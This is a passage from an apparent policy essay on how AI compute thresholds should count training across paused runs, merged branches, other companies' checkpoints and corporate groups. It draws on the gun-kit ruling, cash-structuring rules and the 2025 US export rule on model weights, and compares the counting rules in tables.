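The wording is also a problem, because the Court interpreted the nouns "weapon" and "frame", which can describe unfinished things, while a compute threshold is a number. "Model" is a similar noun, and an engineer would call a checkpoint "the model", so a court could interpret the word to cover a checkpoint. But it could still find that the checkpoint's compute, say 9.0 × 10^24, was below a threshold of 10^25. To cover such a checkpoint, legislators would have to add words like "may readily be trained to exceed" the threshold.

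The EU and California deal with unfinished models by looking at the training the developer plans to do. This works if the same company finishes the training, but it misses a company that stops at 90% and passes the weights to somebody else, which is much closer to what the kit sellers did. A "readily completed" test could cover a developer who publishes a checkpoint just below the threshold along with the remaining data and the code to continue training.

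The case leaves open how much that data and code should matter. The gun companies objected that ATF also looked at templates, tools and instructions when it judged how close a frame was to completion, and the Court declined to decide the point. The Court also did not say in general how complete a kit must be, and compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. ATF's rule excludes raw material such as an unmachined block, which suggests that a file of random weights would be too early to count. A checkpoint could fall anywhere between that file and a finished model.

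Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his dissent that a 1938 law had covered "any part or parts" of a weapon. Congress dropped those words in 1968 and kept only the frame or receiver, so he thought unfinished frames should not count. His argument is a reasonable warning about asking courts to fill in a definition that legislators deliberately narrowed.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the majority, worried that people acting in good faith would struggle to tell what the law covers, even though some violations can lead to prison. He was reassured that most of the penalties apply only to people who know they are breaking the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that companies can send a product to ATF and ask for a classification. AI developers would probably need a similar service under a test based on closeness, whereas a fixed number at least lets them calculate the answer.

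### Cash reporting: whose pieces, and over what period

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank treats several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and the total cash paid in, or the total paid out, is more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must therefore report the deposits once it knows both are theirs.

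The next section of the rules bans "structuring", or splitting transactions to evade the report, and compute structuring is named after it. The ban in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies only when the purpose is evasion, so making two small deposits is not in itself an offence.

The person is easy to identify for the checkpoint, as the developer or anyone acting on its behalf, but a daily period would make no sense. In one day, 4,096 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a developer would need about 290,000 of them to reach 10^25. A one-year period would cover the original 64-day run, but the developer could wait for the year to end before training on another 3 trillion tokens. The EU and California avoid this loophole by following the model's history without a time limit.

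Another cash rule suits a threshold for models better than one that adds up everything a customer does in a period. A business that receives cash for goods or services must also report large amounts, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires it to combine instalments that relate to a single transaction or to related ones. Just as those payments belong together because of what they pay for, training on the first 15 trillion tokens and the last 3 trillion belongs together because both go into the same weights.

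Banking rules also cover companies that share an owner, while California's law on frontier models has no such provision for compute. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from FinCEN, the agency that collects these reports, expands on an earlier ruling about a man who owned three separate companies and regularly used money from one company's account to pay the others' expenses. A similar approach to AI would look at whether two subsidiaries operate independently. If one paid for the other's chips and the same managers directed both rounds of training, their compute should probably count together.

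The ban on structuring could cover cases that an ordinary counting rule cannot. In the chain of companies described earlier, each added 30% to the previous company's model, so none met the EU's one-third criterion. If they had agreed to take turns in order to stay below it, the ban could cover them even though all their calculations were correct. It would not cover independent companies that built on each other's work.

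The counting period can also depend on a person's purpose. Under the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, the money a person carries across the US border is normally totaled over one calendar day, but the total can cover several days if they are trying to evade the reporting requirement. A compute rule could likewise use a short period for routine updates and a longer one when the developer planned the gaps between training runs to avoid the threshold, though a regulator would have to prove that the developer had planned them for that purpose.

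### The 2025 export rule on model weights

The United States has also tried to regulate weights directly as goods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which tightened controls on AI chips and added the weights of some advanced closed models to the list of controlled exports, under entry 4E091. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give the threshold as 10^26 FLOP and estimate that about two publicly available models were above it in April 2025.

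Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the new administration dropped the rule before then. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice of withdrawal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). By late 2026 no replacement control on weights was evident. Policy seemed to be moving away from such controls, since an October 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) concerned a programme to promote American AI exports. The 2025 rule is still the best evidence of what happens when officials try to write export law for weights.

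The rule's main text is still available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule would have required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 partners. BIS would normally have refused licences for companies based elsewhere.

**Published weights.** The control applied only to closed weights, a limit included in the title of Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs and Certain Closed AI* (2025). Published models also affected the threshold for closed ones. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than somebody would need to match the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If a new best published model would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match, a closed model trained with 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP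 would become exempt without any change to its own weights or training history.

This makes sense if the aim is to keep a capability out of other countries, because a licence achieves little once an equally good model is free to download. But it also makes compute harder to count, because a developer would have to estimate how many operations it takes to match another model, and that number falls as training methods improve. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do so.

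The rule did not stop developers from publishing. Its conditions for approved data centres expressly exempted intentional publication of weights, data and code. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. NTIA, which advises on technology policy in the same department as BIS, also held back from restricting open models. Its *Recommendations* favoured monitoring them while keeping the option to restrict them later.

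The rule also applied to weights that a company produced abroad using controlled American chips or computers. A note extended this to foreign-made weights that someone had "further trained or modified via post-training techniques", including fine-tuning and storing the weights in fewer bits. A foreign company therefore could not escape the control by making a small change and calling the result a new model.

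Data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips faced stricter conditions. They needed permission to train a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the 19 listed countries, or for a company based outside them. This wording covers split runs, because a data centre that did only 1% of the training would still have trained the model in part.

The operators could fine-tune a controlled model in other countries if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. For a 300-billion-parameter model trained with 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would have been 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train on another 15 trillion tokens. The EU's one-third criterion is similar, but it determines who is responsible for a model, whereas the export rule limited what work could happen abroad.

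Suppose the developer had trained the larger model to the 90% checkpoint (9.0 × 10^25 FLOP) at home and wanted to do the remaining 1.8 × 10^25 in an approved data centre outside the listed countries. The remainder is only 20% of the compute already used, but the 25% allowance applied to fine-tuning a model that was already controlled, and this one was not. The most natural reading is that the data centre would have needed permission, because it would be training part of a model that ends above 10^26 FLOP. Oddly, the operator would have had more freedom to add 20% to a model that was already over the threshold.

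### Why a share of value does not work for weights

Export law also has a *de minimis* rule for foreign products that contain American components. US controls generally apply to these products only when the controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value. The limit is usually 25%, but it is 10% for a few heavily restricted destinations, and for some sensitive items any amount triggers the controls. Under the 25% limit, a foreign machine worth $100,000 would normally be covered if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20,000.

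This is hard to apply to company B, which downloads A's 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP model and adds 1.8 × 10^24. A contributed 83% of the finished model's compute, but its share measured by price is zero because B downloaded the weights for free. Using the cost of training instead would bring A's share back to 83%, but nobody selling the finished product would value it that way, since a small amount of training on valuable private data could be worth more to customers than all the earlier work.

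The calculation is no easier when B pays. Suppose A licenses its weights for $10 million and B uses them in 1,000 different products, each worth $1 million. The licence comes to $10,000 per product, or 1% of the product's value, although every product contains A's entire model. A manufacturer has to buy another American component for each machine, so the thousandth component costs about as much as the first, whereas B can copy the weights for almost nothing.

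An inspector also cannot find A's 83% in the finished file. B's training may have changed every weight slightly, so the file has no separate American and foreign sections. The 2025 rule avoided these problems because it depended on how a company made the model, specifically which chips produced the weights and, for fine-tuning, what share of the training operations was new.

### What copying changes

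The more basic difficulty is that older rules were written for objects that can be in only one place. A gun company that sells an unfinished frame no longer has it, but if A sends its checkpoint to B, both have it. A week on 4,096 chips takes A's copy over 10^25 FLOP, and B can do the same with its copy elsewhere. A regulator who finds a gun made from a kit knows that the kit has been used up, but a regulator who finds a finished model can't tell from it how many other copies somebody is still training.

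A checkpoint's compute can also count toward more than one total, unlike the parts of a divided good. Two blouses need two sets of components, and a $6,000 deposit cannot also be part of somebody else's deposit. But a hundred companies can start from the same checkpoint, and each can correctly include the checkpoint's 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in its own model's total. A regulator therefore cannot check these totals by comparing quantities going in with quantities coming out, as a customs officer might do at a factory.

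Merging makes separation difficult too. If a machine contains a forbidden component, its owner can often replace it. But when a developer averages two models, a weight of 0.5 in the result could come from 0.4 and 0.6, or from 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who still has one of the originals can recover the other from a plain average by subtraction, but not after the merged model has trained on another trillion tokens. An order to remove one company's contribution would then usually mean going back to an older checkpoint or starting again.

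Recall is harder still. A carmaker can ask owners to bring back a faulty car, and police can trace a gun by its serial number. A developer can delete weights from its own website, but not from the computers of people who downloaded them. Some of those people may have shared the file, or trained it further so that it no longer matches the original. A recall could still persuade large companies to stop offering the model.

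BIS took this risk seriously even for closed models. In its 2025 rule, it warned cloud companies that weights a foreign customer trained on their machines might leave the country because of the weights' "digital nature". Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that cloud companies were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, because otherwise they could be helping to break the law.

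Approved data centres would also have had to monitor and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to controlled weights. The strictest limits would have applied where somebody could extract the weights in six months or less. A 300-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format fills about 600 gigabytes, which could be sent in six months at about 38 kilobytes per second. At the home upload speed that Epoch AI considers typical, sending it would take less than a day.

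How finished a model is is a poor guide to its value. Half a suitcase can't carry anything, and a gun without a barrel is little use as a weapon, but a language model works at every checkpoint after the early ones. Customers may prefer a well-trained model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to an older one above the threshold. More training can even make a model worse at some tasks, as it lowered Thomson's coding score. Customs officials can reasonably ask whether a product is nearly complete, because products usually need to be complete to be useful, but for a model it makes more sense to test what it can do.

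### Chips are still scarce

A good reply to most of this is that producing weights takes far more resources than copying them. The 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP run needed 4,096 chips for about 64 days, during which the developer could not use them for other work. Chips, electricity and time behave much more like ordinary goods than weights do, so older rules should apply better to the training than to the finished file.

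The 2025 export rule shows the difference because it handled chips in the traditional way. Each year, exporters could send a foreign company computing power equivalent to up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence. The limit covered shipments from all exporters to the same ultimate parent company, so splitting an order among ten suppliers or ten subsidiaries would not have raised it. The rule therefore defined the person and the period, as cash reporting rules must, and regulators could check the total by counting boxes of chips.

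Approved operators also had to account for their chips twice a year, including any they lost, damaged, moved or resold, but a similar inventory would not work for a published checkpoint.

Limits on chips only slow down training, though, and some were high. The rule allowed most countries outside the partner group about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, or double that by agreement. A company with all 50,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months at 40% utilisation, while a company with only one year's allowance of 1,700 chips would need about 4.7 years.

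If that second company got a copy of the checkpoint at 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, it could do the last 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP on the same 1,700 chips in less than six months. It would not need to import any more chips, and the company that trained the checkpoint would still have its own copy.

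## The counting rules compared on the same training histories

The laws and proposals described so far differ mainly in what they count. A rule can measure a model by counting the operations in each training run separately, counting every operation in the model's lineage once, or adding the full totals of all the models that went into it. A rule can also measure a developer by the total compute the developer uses for training in a fixed period, its number of chips, or its spending.

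Five training histories, all set near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, show where these options disagree.

- One run over three sites: a developer trains the 100-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, with a third of the chips at each site.
- Paused and resumed: the developer trains the model on 15 trillion tokens, stops for some months, and trains it on 3 trillion more.
- Continued by another company: A trains the model on 15 trillion tokens and publishes it, and B independently trains it on 3 trillion more.
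- Two branches merged: a developer trains a checkpoint with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, trains two branches from it with 1.5 × 10^24 each, and averages them.
- Eight unrelated models: a developer trains eight models from scratch in one year, using 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and never combines them.

The hardware threshold in the table is a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP per second. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, Aguirre's proposal would begin licensing or monitoring at that level. Every developer in the table has 4,096 H100s. The spending threshold is $1 billion a year, and spending includes only the cost of chip time at Heim and Koessler's price. The other figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so their threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

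| What the rule counts | One run, three sites | Paused and resumed | Continued by another company | Two branches merged | Eight unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each run alone | 10.8, above | 9.0, below | 9.0, below | 6.0, below | 2.0, below |
| Lineage, each operation once | 10.8, above | 10.8, above | 10.8, above | 9.0, below | 2.0, below |
| Every lineage in full | 10.8, above | 10.8, above | 10.8, above | 15.0, above | 2.0, below |
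| Developer's total in a calendar year | 10.8, above | 10.8, above, if both rounds fall in one year | A 9.0, B 1.8, both below | 9.0, below | 16.0, above |
| Peak speed of the hardware | Above | Above | Both above | Above | Above |
| Company's yearly spending | $7.6 million, below | $7.6 million, below | A $6.3 million, B $1.3 million, both below | $6.3 million, below | $11.2 million, below |

### Where the results change

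Counting each run separately works for training split across the three sites, provided the law defines a run by the weights it produces rather than the building where it takes place. It fails if the developer pauses training, because the largest single run is then only 9.0 × 10^24 operations and the developer has no duties.

When B continues A's training, a lineage count puts the finished model above the threshold but doesn't determine who is responsible for it. Under the EU's one-third criterion, B's 20% is too little to make B responsible.

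The merged model is above the threshold only if the rule counts the shared checkpoint twice, so two jurisdictions with the same 10^25 threshold could treat the same model differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that this could happen among US states, because laws that look alike may resolve such details differently.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared checkpoint once when a developer merges branches, which gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. When a developer uses existing models as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts network, however, they suggest taking the largest total among those models instead of the sum. If the developer of the eight unrelated models later joined them in this way, the starting figure would be 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP by their method and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP by addition. They prefer the maximum because it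 is practical and because they think joining models mostly reuses existing abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

### Adding up a developer's year

With 4,096 H100s, the developer of the eight models can train each in about two weeks and all of them in about 16 weeks. The total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, although no single model took more than a fifth of the threshold. If the law required the developer to evaluate a powerful model, it would have to choose among eight models, none of which gives any particular reason for concern.

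Raising the yearly limit to 2 × 10^25 would exempt this developer, but it would also exempt the one that trained a single model with 1.08 × 10^25. No yearly limit can cover the second developer without also covering the first, because the first has the higher total.

A yearly total also misses the model that A and B trained between them, and it misses the paused model if the second round of training falls in the next calendar year. Counting over any twelve consecutive months would fix the problem with the paused model, unless the pause lasted more than a year.

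Developer totals make more sense as a warning signal, as in Seferis and Fist's proposal for cloud companies. The totals could also support duties that apply to a developer as a whole, such as reporting its yearly compute.

### Records, checks and mistakes

| What the rule counts | What the developer records | What a regulator can check | Who is wrongly covered | Who is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
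| Each run alone | Chips, hours and tokens for each run | Cloud records for one job | Developers of large but weak models | Anyone who divides the training into several runs |
| Lineage, each operation once | Every stage and branch, and the history of any inherited weights | Logs and checkpoints, if every earlier developer kept them | A company that changes a large model only slightly, if the law makes it responsible | Developers of students distilled from much larger models |
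| Every lineage in full | The total for each model that contributed | The same totals | Developers who merge branches or average checkpoints | Developers of distilled students |
| Developer's yearly total | All chip time spent on training | Cloud bills, after subtracting other uses | Developers of many small models | Companies that inherit weights or train slowly |
| Peak speed of the hardware | The number, type, location and connections of chips | Sales records and the chips themselves | Companies that only run finished models | Companies that train for a long time on fewer chips |
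| Company's yearly spending | Research spending across the corporate group | Company accounts | Large companies with weak models | Small companies with capable models |

Following a lineage takes the most paperwork. Erben and colleagues would reduce it by not requiring detailed records of work that together makes up less than 20% of the training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. This is sensible for a model far from the threshold, but a developer near it would need at least a rough figure for the smaller pieces. In the paused history, for example, the second round is 17% of the total, so a developer that left it out would report 9.0 × 10^24.

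They also propose that the regulator take the geometric mean of the chip and token estimates (the square root of their product), so that developers can't pick whichever is lower. If one method gave 1.08 × 10^25 and the other 7.7 × 10^24, the official figure would be 9.1 × 10^24. This method doesn't determine which training to include in the estimates.

Adding lineages in full is a poor way to classify models, but it gives a useful upper bound on training compute. If a developer merges two models with reported totals of 4.0 × 10^24 each, the merged model can't have taken more than 8.0 × 10^24, however much training the two share. The developer has to work out the overlap only when the sum is above the threshold.

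### Counting chips

The hardware row gives the same result for every history, because peak speed doesn't depend on what the chips are used for. A company that used its 4,096 H100s only to answer customers' questions would also be above the limit. A company with 1,000 H100s would be just below it, but at 40% utilisation it could reach 10^25 FLOP in under ten months.

Most proposals with hardware limits therefore combine them with limits on training. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Four specify compute thresholds, and three of those limit both total compute and hardware. MIRI's draft agreement also limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. If B's 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP counted as post-training, it would be 18 times that limit, and checking this would not require knowing how much compute A had used.

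A government could catch slower training by lowering the hardware limit, but it would have to monitor more people. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that a lower limit makes tracking harder and more intrusive. It also considers asking internet providers to look for data traffic that suggests distributed training, although a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

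### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should focus on the large companies developing the most advanced AI rather than on particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could also count spending on compute alone.

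Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds mainly because legislators would have to keep answering new technical questions. Suppose a model continues to learn while customers use it. If all the computing used to run it counts as training, almost any popular model will eventually pass the threshold. Or suppose a model above the threshold helps its developer find a better design, and the next model needs so little compute that it falls below the threshold. They say such questions have many possible answers, and the law would have to choose one clearly. Companies' spending changes more slowly, and legislators understand it better.

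They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that did better than many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Other risks don't come from a single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or it may have two models that are dangerous only when used together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drug doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, an AI company could report at regular intervals on new abilities or dangerous behaviour in any of its models, with an extra report before a major decision. Pausing, branching or merging training wouldn't matter for these reports.

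The Trump administration may be considering a related idea. Lawfare says the executive branch is actively considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The law would still have to define a frontier developer.

Regulating companies by their spending still requires someone to add up that spending, and a developer could divide it among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this, for example through the common-control tests used in banking, and that attempts would be obvious among so few companies. Their sample wording is weaker in how it handles time, because it counts spending by calendar year. A company that spent $900 million in each of three years would never reach the threshold, although it had spent $2.7 billion in total.

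### A small company with a capable model

The more serious objection is that a small company can have a very capable model without paying for most of its training. B spends about $1.3 million on chip time, roughly a thousandth of the sample threshold, and gets the best model in the table. Making a model more dangerous might cost even less. The training that made Snowdon do worse on safety tests would cost a few hundred dollars at Heim and Koessler's price.

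If A is a large company, a company-based law can regulate how it tests and publishes its model, but does not apply to B afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models behind the frontier and say they don't have a very good answer. If only a few companies had such models, a second company-based rule might cover them. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on possessing or using the models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more trust in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse.

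They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, which seems right. A legislature could also combine the approaches by regulating any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations or spends a certain amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a possible intermediate step, and the state laws already combine a compute test with a revenue condition for their strictest duties. But any such combination again requires deciding whether A's compute counts towards B's model.

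### A threshold that follows the largest run

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 for 2028.

By comparison, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35. A regulator could announce the current threshold every three months and know roughly how much work to expect.

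The evidence since then is limited. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be above that threshold. This fits Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025, but it is a weak test because about 30 of the models already existed when they made the forecast. Only two of the listed models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, compared with a median forecast of seven by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80.

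The list does show how much a relative threshold would change. The largest run on it is Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates are above it, and the example model, at 1.08 × 10^25, would be below it. In late 2023, when the largest run was about 5 × 10^25, the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^24, and the same model would have been at more than twice that.

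Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of the law. If regulators want to examine the newest capabilities, they can reasonably stop watching older models. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, a model with that ability is just as dangerous after other models have overtaken it. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, and suggest linking it to the largest run as one way to update it.

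The counting rule matters more when the threshold is relative, because the regulator uses the rule both to set the threshold and to measure each model against it. Suppose the threshold is 10% of the leading model's compute, and the leading developer pre-trains a model with 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP and later adds 1.0 × 10^26. The threshold is 4.0 × 10^25 if only the largest run counts, and 5.0 × 10^25 if the whole lineage counts. A competitor's model at 4.5 × 10^25 is above the first threshold and below the second. The competitor also can't calculate the threshold if the leader keeps its compute secret.

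The forecasts also depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. By the same method, A's and B's models would count as one. If a regulator had to deal separately with every company in B's position, it could have many more cases than forecast.

### Designating models by their abilities

Regulators could instead test the finished model. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, another study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests combining scores from many benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways models' scores rise and fall together. Regulators could then use the measure to identify models that match the most advanced ones.

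This avoids adding up compute for a model that already exists. The merged model gets the same score whether its total is 9.0 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25, and B's model gets the same score whoever paid for the earlier training. The European Commission can already designate capable models below the compute threshold.

But the tests come only after training, and regulators can't test every model. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Regulators need a quick way to decide which to test first. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. And after a test shows that B's model is dangerous, the law still needs a rule for deciding whether A or B is responsible.

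### A rough count as a first filter

The best defence of an imperfect count is Heim and Koessler's argument that compute should only select models for a closer look. They think a crude but easy measure is good enough to justify requiring a developer to notify the regulator and test its model, but that any costly safety precautions should depend on the test results. The developer might have to take some precautions early, but could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

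Other regulators already use thresholds this way. Heim and Koessler mention the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before doing a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act classes online platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users. User numbers could also help identify widely used AI models, but only after release.

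If compute is used only as a filter, small counting errors do little harm. Heim and Koessler note that the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so exactly how it was measured was not critical. At that rate, the 20% difference between 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.08 × 10^25 is about seven weeks of growth. Counting the merged model's shared checkpoint twice adds 67%, or a little over four months of growth. A developer wrongly included faces a real but limited burden of extra testing.

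This argument doesn't justify every counting rule. Counting each run alone would still let a developer avoid the filter by pausing training. Heim and Koessler's own advice to count only pre-training is out of date for models like Composer 2.5, where a count that stopped at the base model would record only 15% of the compute. A filter can tolerate an error of 20%, but it isn't much use when the true figure is nearly seven times higher. So even a rough count has to include compute from across the model's lineage, though it can ignore small fine-tunes and disputes over the last few percent.

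Compute thresholds have also become a less reliable filter for reasons that more accurate counting can't fix. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems before answering, can achieve more with less compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o using less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also spent longer on each answer.

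*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold laws and found that none imposes duties based on the computing a model uses to answer questions. According to the paper, training compute is still a useful way to identify potentially capable models. But if a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP becomes dangerous when it is given more computing time to answer a question, it will still fall below the EU threshold, however accurately its training compute is counted.
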